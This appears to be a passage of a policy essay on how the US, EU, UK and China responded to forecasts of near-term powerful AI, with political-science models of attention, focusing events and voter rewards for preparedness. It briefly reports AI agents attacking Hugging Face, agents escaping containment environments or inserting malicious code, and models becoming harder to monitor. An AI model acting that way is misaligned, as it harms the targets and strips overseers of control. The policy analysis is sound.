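The win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Money often failed in contested races. Public First spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he still lost his primary to an opponent who had $8 million of help from the other side. Leading the Future then put more than $4 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, and its candidate lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely stayed out of general election races.

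Campaign money is probably better at stopping laws than at winning elections. A bill needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so its opponents have to win over only a few people. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes after the election. Private lobbying may matter more than donations, given Garcia's account of executives phoning the president, but the public sees little of it. One exception is the pressure to cut the government's testing period to 14 days, though the industry got only part of what it wanted.

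The AI industry is also divided, so "industry pressure" is too simple an explanation for what the government did. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the June order. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million but cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and he later signed the accord for the company.

A Democratic Congress cannot easily pass binding rules over Trump's veto, but it can demand information. Senator Ed Markey has promised to send AI executives many subpoenas. Committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent and could use them to obtain the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, will also join the House.

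But voters were reacting mainly to prices, jobs and data centres, not to forecasts of superintelligence. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants to pause new data centres until the state has tougher rules for building and running them, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026). If enough states did this, they might slow AI development considerably without anyone in office expecting powerful AI soon, but they would have nothing ready if it arrived anyway.

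### Inertia or deliberate acceleration?

The lack of binding rules on AI companies could mean either that the government was too slow to regulate them or that it wanted AI to advance quickly. The steps officials actively took are more useful for distinguishing between the two.

Deliberate acceleration explains the White House's record between January 2025 and April 2026 much better than inertia does. Trump repealed Biden's reporting rule on his first day, whereas a merely slow administration would have left it in place. His administration then supported three attempts to override state laws, cancelled the signing of an order that was already voluntary, and cut the order's testing period by two-thirds. Officials told the Justice Department's task force to advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". They explained most of these choices in public, usually by pointing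 to China.

Under the rule for acting early, this administration treats *r* as negative for most restraints, meaning it thinks they would make the outcome worse. That belief may be wrong, but it is compatible with short timelines. Trump wrote that many people consider the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He seems to have accepted the part of the warning about AI's power but rejected the part about its danger.

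A desire to speed up AI development explains the administration's later actions less well. The June order and the accord both call for companies to accept some checks, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic hindered a leading American developer. After Mythos, the administration was probably trying to deal with a few specific dangers as long as this did not slow the companies down. Its slow public response to the Hugging Face attack could mean that officials did not care much, or that they needed two months to agree.

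Congress's record looks much more like inertia than a commitment to acceleration. It failed to pass rules for frontier AI, but it also failed to pass the override of state laws, which would have helped the companies. The Senate voted against that override by 99 to 1.

The best test is whether officials take inexpensive measures that would slow nobody down, such as planning for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. An administration that favours speed but takes the danger seriously should want such plans, so disbelief or inertia would explain their absence better than a desire for speed. The plans would probably be classified, so outsiders may learn more from what happens to the next transparency bill. If the bill dies in committee, that will suggest inertia, while a veto by Trump would suggest a deliberate choice.

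## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and China did

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that she and her colleagues expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. The Commission drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, so she had more power to act on her forecast than most people with short timelines. Six months later, the Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

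### The forecast in the budget speech

Von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). The EU sets its budget seven years at a time and allocates 90% of the money at the start. She recalled that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then gave natural disasters as another example of events whose timing nobody could predict. She did not propose any policy for AI that reasons like a person.

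She had been more careful in February. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris, she told other leaders that "some expect" such models within a year, rather than the "we" she used in May.

*President of European Commission expects human-level AI* (2025), a LessWrong post, took the speech as a sign that the range of respectable opinion on AI had shifted. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. The Commission eventually supplied quotations from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, according to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025).

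On 10 November the group published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and asked the Commission to check such claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence (quoted in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year and meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

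The scientists were right to criticise the Commission's evidence. All three executives gain if people believe that AI is about to become far more capable, and the Commission could have cited people with less commercial interest. But a commercial motive doesn't make a forecast false. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the scientists also wrote that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But METR had published its first time-horizon measurements two months before the speech, and they were at least some evidence of rapid progress. Nobody can check whether von der Leyen's forecast came true, because she never defined "approaching" human reasoning.

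The Commission's reply doesn't fit what she said, since "we expect this to happen already next year" is plainly a prediction. The reply is still consistent with her case for a flexible budget, which required only a modest chance of a surprise. The quick retreat suggests that the Commission had never based its planning on the forecast.

### Building more AI

Shrishak and Birhane (2025) think the forecast did shape policy. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, they point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which describes the next generation of models as a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which tells organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. The Commission was mobilising about €1 billion for that strategy (European Commission, *Apply AI Strategy*). The EU also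 wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Shrishak and Birhane note that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

These plans are weak evidence that the Commission expected AGI soon. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could support all of them, and a seven-year building programme is slow if AI will reason like a person next year. Shrishak and Birhane complain, much as the AI Now Institute does about the United States, that when officials do repeat a short timeline, they use it as a reason to build and adopt more AI.

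### What the EU postponed and what it kept

One part of the AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

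The other part covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or controlling a medical device. These rules apply mainly to the companies that make or use such systems, however capable the underlying model is.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed only the rules for high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the final regulation to 29 June 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws now start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that produce intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

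The postponement does not directly contradict von der Leyen's forecast. If she feared a model that could escape control or break into a power grid, the relevant rules were those for general-purpose models, which stayed on schedule. Legislators said they delayed the other rules because technical standards, official guidance and national regulators were all late (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Without finished standards, companies can't easily show that they comply.

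Von der Leyen's forecast is still in some tension with the delay. If AI approached human reasoning in 2026, employers and banks would let it make more decisions, and the high-risk rules would matter sooner. The Commission could have planned for this by spending heavily on finishing the standards, or by bringing in a few simple duties on time. Instead it postponed the rules because the standards were late, which suggests that its officials probably hadn't connected their president's forecast to their own timetable.

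### The EU's response to the events of 2026

The Commission was in contact with leading companies before its enforcement powers began. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in May 2026, and that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access. The powers took effect about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The timing was lucky, since the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, as such models became important.

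Von der Leyen returned to the subject on 16 September in her annual State of the Union address. She warned about models that help build better versions of themselves and said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. She also promised work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models and giving early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that her steps against AI-enabled hacking amounted to partnerships and a meeting.

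She cited the Hugging Face attack and cases of AI agents escaping the environments built to contain them or inserting malicious code. As in the budget speech, she also relied on statements by company heads. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." This time the executives were asking for restraint, which is harder to dismiss as marketing, although a slowdown might suit companies already ahead. Ten months after the scientists' letter, she could also have pointed to an assessment by the Commission's own experts.

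Those experts were by then doing relevant work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, briefed an advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter rules, but a worried regulator should ask questions like these.

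Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers thought that asking questions was not enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they asked EU leaders to back the full range of penalties, up to removing a model from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company had used. Developing that ability would take a long time, because the EU would have to hire and train people to do the checks.

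National leaders were more interested in catching up. On 13 November they met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, joined by Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. Von der Leyen told them that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. She also described plans for seven very large computing centres costing around €30 billion. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this scheme had stalled. President Macron said there was no time to lose. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later.

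European officials had reason to worry about dependence, because in June Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026). At the end of November, an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). European officials are willing to work to short deadlines when the danger is falling behind. But in September von der Leyen had said that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most from it, which Soares and Jahangir (2026) call a major shift from 2025 in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*.

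### Britain's taskforce and its missing bill

The British government moved much faster in 2023, by creating a small body. In April it announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with £100 million of initial funding, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In June it chose as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that spring for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". He reported to both the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, just over six months after the first announcement, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park.

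AI companies offered researchers several times a civil servant's salary, so the government let the institute add a special allowance for technical staff. The institute later advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, more than half of it from the allowance. This was still well below what a leading AI company would pay, but it was enough to attract people who wanted the work.

The new body needed no act of Parliament, and no existing department had to give up a job it valued. But the institute cannot compel developers to let it test their models before release, and it cannot stop a release if the results are bad. Unlike Biden's reporting rule, it survived a change of government. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security.

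Legislation has gone much less well. Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no bill. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

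Labour had a very large majority in the House of Commons, so unlike an American president it could have passed a short bill. But ministers cared more about attracting AI investment and not diverging far from Washington after Trump's election, and they had become caught up in a dispute over whether companies could train AI on copyrighted work. By 2025 they were considering a broad bill that would also deal with copyright, which would have given many more people reasons to object.

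On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. There are good arguments for both, but neither would come quickly. Anyone who expects short timelines should probably prefer a few clauses giving the existing institute the right to test frontier models and see incident reports, and ministers could add the rest later.

Lord Leong's answer in the House of Lords showed that the British government knew of short timelines, so the bill seems to be missing mostly because it was a low priority. But ministers may have considered voluntary testing enough, since the institute was getting access to important models without a law.

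### What China's official documents contain

In April 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so the Politburo may not have been aiming for AGI in the Western sense. The city of Beijing used the same phrase in a package of support measures the following month. Neither the Politburo nor the city said when a machine might be able to do most intellectual work.

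The target dates in Chinese policy are for adopting AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. These targets fit the expectation that AI will spread like electricity, but a plan for 2035 would seem odd to someone who expected superintelligence in 2028.

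Chinese officials have acknowledged the more extreme dangers. A safety framework that a national standards committee published in 2024 includes the risk that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. But it treats this as a future possibility, again without a date, and the framework is not law. China adopted binding rules on generative AI quickly. Regulators published a draft in April 2023, and a revised version took effect that August. These rules mainly concern the content that public chatbots produce, and controlling content was already a priority of the Chinese state.

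After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese government may have avoided the term "Super Intelligence" because it implied a forecast the government did not share, or only because the term was associated with Trump. Agreeing to talk about incidents is useful even if the two sides disagree about superintelligence.

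Very little is known about what Chinese leaders think privately. No survey like IST's covers them, and former officials do not give long interviews about what they expected and why they held back. Their actions are hard to interpret too. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would want its own advanced chips, but so would one that resented American export controls. A government that expected AGI might also keep its most ambitious programme secret. Still, the published plans do not support the confidence with which some Americans say that China is racing to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders mostly want factories and hospitals to use AI, they might give up less than Washington assumes by agreeing to slow down the most dangerous research.

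### New bodies and old ones

The table compares how long the main measures took, from the first formal step.

| Measure | First step | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Draft, April 2023 | In force August 2023 | 4 months |
| UK taskforce | Announced April 2023 | Became an institute in November 2023 | 6 months |
| EU Omnibus | Proposed November 2025 | Final regulation, June 2026 | 7 months |
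| UK frontier AI bill | Promised July 2024 | No bill by September 2026 | 26 months so far |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Act proposed April 2021 | Enforceable since August 2026 | over 5 years |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Act proposed April 2021 | Due December 2027 | over 6½ years |

The British taskforce started quickly because it could hire people for a new job instead of persuading existing staff to change theirs. The EU's AI Office, which dates from 2024, had the same advantage. The EU's high-risk rules were delayed because they depended on standards committees and on regulators in 27 countries, most of which had plenty of other work. China used existing ministries and local governments instead of creating a new body. Its leaders gave them measurable targets for promoting AI, which most of them were glad to do. Their performance is only weak evidence of how well the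 same officials would carry out an order to hold AI back.

The fast measures were also the least demanding. The Omnibus mostly relieved companies of duties, and the British institute asked only for volunteers, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from using a new body. A new body also needs powers that only older institutions can give it. Britain created its institute first and never gave it those powers. The EU started on its law in 2021 and set up its AI Office only in early 2024, when the law was nearly finished. This took much longer, but as a result the Commission could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. For a government with perhaps two years of warning, it is better to start by creating the body, as Britain did, provided that ministers introduce the bill granting its powers while it is still hiring.

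## How governments divide their attention

Britain's frontier AI bill seems to have stalled because ministers ranked it below other work, not because anyone had refuted the forecasts behind it. The best-known theory of this kind of neglect is punctuated equilibrium, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s. They argue that policy on most subjects barely moves for years and then changes a great deal at once. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) turned this idea into a general model of how governments handle information.

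### Too much information, too little attention

Governments rarely lack information. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies compete to supply it, so officials receive far more than they can use. A government can divide thousands of small matters among its offices, but its leaders deal with major issues almost one at a time. An urgent problem, such as a strike or a hospital crisis, can move ahead of the issues already waiting, so an issue that is always important but never urgent can wait indefinitely without anyone deciding to neglect it.

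Ideally, an official would weigh every indicator of a problem by its relevance and reliability, then adjust policy to the weighted total. Jones and Baumgartner think that people usually fix on one indicator instead. They simulated the effects of this with five indicators, giving one a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each.

Suppose officials weighed AI policy in the same way, giving a weight of 0.8 to the race with China and 0.05 to forecasts of AGI. If the forecasts became much more alarming, rising from 0 to 10, the officials' overall assessment would rise by 0.5. A one-point rise in concern about China would raise it by 0.8. Their policy would still depend mainly on China, even though they neither ignored nor disbelieved the forecasts. Buchanan's account of his own priorities is close to this.

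The weights can also change suddenly, as they did when photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib appeared. American policymakers already had plenty of information about problems at the prison but had treated it as irrelevant.

### A threshold for action

Attention is only part of what Jones and Baumgartner call institutional friction. Someone has to notice a problem, gather information about it, get the necessary people to agree and then carry out the decision. Each step takes effort, and people will not make that effort in response to a weak signal.

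In the simplest version of the model, *S* is the strength of the signal, *T* is the threshold it has to reach and *R* is the government's response:

*R* = 0 if *S* < *T*

*R* = *b* × *S* if *S* ≥ *T*

Here *b* sets how strongly the government responds once it acts. Jones and Baumgartner also assume that an unaddressed signal carries over and adds to the next one. The five-year example below uses invented numbers, with a threshold of 10 and *b* equal to 1.

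| Year | New signal | Signal including earlier years | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A government without friction would respond with 3, 4, 2, 5 and 3. This one does nothing for three years and then responds with 14 in year 4, almost three times that year's signal. It is catching up, although the response looks like panic. It would overreact if *b* rose once the issue became popular and everyone wanted to be seen acting. With *b* at 1.5 in year 4, the response would be 21 to a problem of size 14.

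Accumulated pressure can also disappear. If the signal in year 3 had been −6 instead of 2, the totals would have been 3, 7, 1, 6 and 9, and the government would not have acted. The poor reception of GPT-5 in 2025 probably had this effect on White House advisers such as Sriram Krishnan. One disappointing product can cancel the pressure from several years of warnings, even if it is weak evidence about the long-run trend.

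The timing of US policy in 2026 fits the model. The White House asked almost nothing of AI companies for over a year, then produced an order, an accord and a task force within about four months. The size of the response fits less well, because none of these measures placed a binding duty on the companies. Presidential announcements may plausibly have a lower threshold than acts of Congress, which would explain the lack of binding duties, but a model with a separate threshold for every institution can fit almost any record.

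### What budgets show

Budgets provide a better test because governments publish thousands of comparable figures. If officials adjusted spending in proportion to many independent signals, the yearly changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should produce more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would, and fewer moderate ones.

Jones and Baumgartner measured the inflation-adjusted percentage change in each category of US federal spending for every year from 1947 to 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year. On a graph, the changes form a tall, narrow peak with long tails. A few increases were so extreme that the standard deviation of the raw figures was 343 percentage points. Elsewhere, Jones, Baumgartner and James True counted a rise of more than 20% or a cut of more than 15% as a punctuation. According to *Explaining Punctuations*, such changes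 in federal spending were spread fairly evenly between 1947 and 2009, apart from a jump in large increases in 2009, the year of the stimulus package.

The standard measure of this shape is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when the tails are fatter. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulations, the kurtosis was 2.94 when officials weighed five indicators equally and 5.65 when one indicator had a weight of 0.8. They also ran a million periods of a model in which a government responds partially to signals below a threshold. The result resembled the American budget, but the real budget had a sharper peak and fatter tails, so this kind of friction cannot be the whole explanation.

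Other countries show the same pattern. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that the distribution of budget changes had the same general shape in parliamentary and presidential systems and at each level of government. Differences between countries matched differences in their formal institutions. Within each country that Baumgartner (2009) studied, change was more punctuated in institutions where decisions were harder to reach.

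Jones and his co-authors went further and said that budget changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of a change of size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. If *a* were 2, for example, changes of 100% would be a hundredth as common as changes of 10%. This claim is less secure, because researchers often test for a power law by checking whether the data form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and other distributions can look nearly straight too. Jones, who had helped make the original claim, warned about this with Fatke and Breunig in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020). *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014) found that the fat tails themselves are highly robust.

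Fat tails can arise without friction. Each spending category has only a few decades of data, so researchers combine many categories, and this alone can create fat tails. Suppose changes in every programme's spending are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2% in half the programmes and 10% in the other half. Each programme then changes as the theory predicts it would without friction, but the combined data have a kurtosis of about 5.6, almost the same as in the simulation with one dominant indicator. Baumgartner's comparison of institutions is stronger evidence for friction, because it tests whether punctuation increases as decisions become harder to make.

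The distribution also cannot show whether a government was wrong to ignore a signal. A budget that barely changes for ten years may reflect neglect, or the programme may have had the right amount of money. The distribution is no help in predicting when the next large change will come or which policy area it will affect. For AI policy, the budget evidence suggests only that several years of inaction are normal even for real problems, and that they are a poor guide to what a government will do next.

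### Problems, solutions and politics

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon gave a different account of how an issue gets to the front of the queue. His theory is one of several that, as *Essays on Policy Dynamics* notes, had already described policy as moving in small steps with occasional lurches. Kingdon thought that three things develop largely independently:

- problems, meaning conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about
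- solutions, which specialists often work on for years before anyone wants them
- politics, including elections, the public mood and changes of personnel.

A major change becomes likely when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, so people who want a change have to be ready to connect their proposal to whatever problem has just become prominent.

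A forecast of AGI is at a disadvantage in all three of Kingdon's streams. Officials monitor existing conditions such as unemployment, crime and hospital waiting lists, but a forecast describes one that does not exist yet. Its supporters also had few worked-out ideas for what to do, as Lee and Sullivan both complained in 2025. The politics were unfavourable too, because Trump had promised to remove rules. On Kingdon's account, even if everyone in the White House had believed in short timelines, the administration might still have done very little that year.

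By the end of 2026 a policy window was at least partly open. AI agents had attacked a real company, RAND and others had published lists of measures, and voters had turned against AI. If Congress acts before it closes, it will probably choose from proposals that already exist as bills, such as transparency rules modelled on California's, which may not be the ones that matter most if timelines are short. An official who wants something more ambitious would need the text ready, which is another reason to write break-glass plans early.

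Kingdon's theory is better as a checklist than as a forecasting tool. After any law passes, a historian can find a problem, a solution and a political change that came together. It is much harder to predict when the three will come together and open a policy window.

### Events that focus attention

A disaster can quickly change what officials see as a problem. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied these focusing events in the 1990s. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. He found that these events are more likely to change policy when organised groups are ready to use them.

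Even a well-founded forecast meets almost none of these conditions. It emerges gradually, specialists know of it years before the public does, and it has no victims. The Hugging Face attack met most of them, but it killed nobody and harmed a company that few voters had heard of.

Hurricane Katrina shows how a disaster can prompt a government to act on a known risk. By January 2005, experts were already calling flood protection in California's Central Valley a ticking time bomb. The state took large-scale action only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which would get little direct benefit. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, cite this as evidence that a disaster can make voters value preparation.

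They also think the effect is short-lived. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed one answer instead of two, and some repairs had been done by then, so the real loss of interest was probably smaller. Interest had also faded after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began to improve the city's flood defences after that storm, with completion due in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina arrived.

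Focusing events also direct attention to dangers like the one that has just occurred. Katrina led to stronger levees, the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to much stricter airport security, and the American testing order that followed Mythos covered cyberattacks. A government that relies on such events will be best prepared for a repeat of the last one. It also depends on the first serious AI disaster being small enough to recover from and early enough to leave time for a response.

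### What voters reward

Elected officials also have to consider whether voters will reward them for preparing. Healy and Malhotra studied this using presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the more than 3,100 US counties. For each county, they combined data on the vote for the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief and on preparedness over the three years before the election. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

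When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and most of the estimates were slightly negative. Voters did not reward even preparedness projects completed within a single term, so the fact that many projects finish under a later president cannot be the only reason.

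To estimate what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra looked at disaster damage in counties that had received more of it over the previous two presidential terms. They calculated the return in four steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage over the next term by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so this saved about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million.
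4. Dividing the saving by the cost gives about $7.37 for each dollar.

Levees and dams last for more than one electoral term. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness saves about $15 in total, assuming that the projects lose 6% of their effectiveness a year and discounting future savings at 4% a year. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

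The $15 figure is much less certain than people who quote it tend to suggest. Statistical error alone allows for anything from about $1.60 to $13 in the first term. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably achieve less. *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) gives a range of $1.15 to $7 for American studies of this kind, including Healy and Malhotra's. Even at the bottom of that range, preparedness saved more than it cost.

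*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would prioritise preventing disasters and 20% would prioritise relief. The researchers also described governors seeking re-election who had or had not increased each kind of spending, and told respondents that the increases had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

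People can easily approve of prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for real votes and found 11 disaster-preparedness proposals that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to them at general elections over the same period. The sample is small, and legislatures may have put forward only proposals they expected to pass, some of them just after a disaster. Still, voters who were indifferent to prevention would be unlikely to have approved nine of the 11.

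The two studies may disagree because their voters knew different things. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted when most of them probably knew nothing about preparedness spending in their county, while Gilens and colleagues told people about the spending before asking how they would vote. Voters may well want prevention but fail to reward it because they never hear about it, whereas anyone who receives a relief cheque knows about it. Healy and Malhotra found a hint of this. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. The president's party did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part, although other differences between the counties might explain this.

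Officials may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short, one of the three researchers, as saying that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention.

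Voters might know about a measure and still doubt that it works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in a flood-prone part of Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates with different records. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when respondents knew that the preparations had reduced the damage, they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief. There was also some evidence that they rewarded preparedness more after repeatedly seeing it succeed.

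This is discouraging for a politician who wants to prepare for AGI. Southern Malawi floods almost every year, so voters there can find out which dams hold. AGI would arrive only once, and if nothing terrible happens, nobody will know whether the preparations worked or were never needed. Hartmann also describes a theoretical model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which voters are less sure than politicians that a danger is real, and so suspect that money for prevention is really enriching someone. Voters who have heard that AGI is industry hype could easily suspect the same, particularly if AI companies asked for the money. However, none of these studies asked about AI, which was already unpopular with voters by the 2026 midterms. Politicians may therefore be overestimating the electoral risk of a safety measure that they explain well.

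### Slow laws and doubling times

Delay does more harm when the problem grows exponentially. If a measure of AI progress doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in the *L* months a law takes to come into effect. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months over the longer period and every four months recently, though the newest figures are uncertain.

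| Time to make the law | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Suppose legislators start work on a bill when the best AI systems can complete tasks that take a person two hours. If that task length doubles every four months, after 24 months it would be 64 times as long, at 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it would be about 22 hours. If the bill also waited eight months before anyone started work on it, the total increase with a four-month doubling time would be 256-fold.

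When warning signs grow exponentially, slow lawmaking can also delay a government more than a high standard of evidence. If the signal doubles every four months, a government that demands evidence twice as strong loses only four months. Cutting the time needed to make a law from 24 months to 12 saves as much time as acting on evidence one-eighth as strong. Persuading sceptical ministers to act on weaker evidence may therefore achieve less than giving them a law they can pass quickly. This argument holds only if the signal keeps growing smoothly and officials can see it, which the disputes over METR's newest figures make doubtful.

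A 64-fold increase in task length over two years would not necessarily make AI 64 times more dangerous. The danger also depends on what the work is, who controls the model, what it has access to and how good the defences are. Being able to tidy up code for much longer might add almost no danger, while a small improvement might be enough to let a model break into a power grid. Whether the 50% success rate behind METR's figures is high enough also depends on the use. It is far too low for flying an aircraft, but a hacker who can try five times would succeed at least once about 97% of the time if the attempts were independent. They often aren't, since a model may fail at the same task every time.

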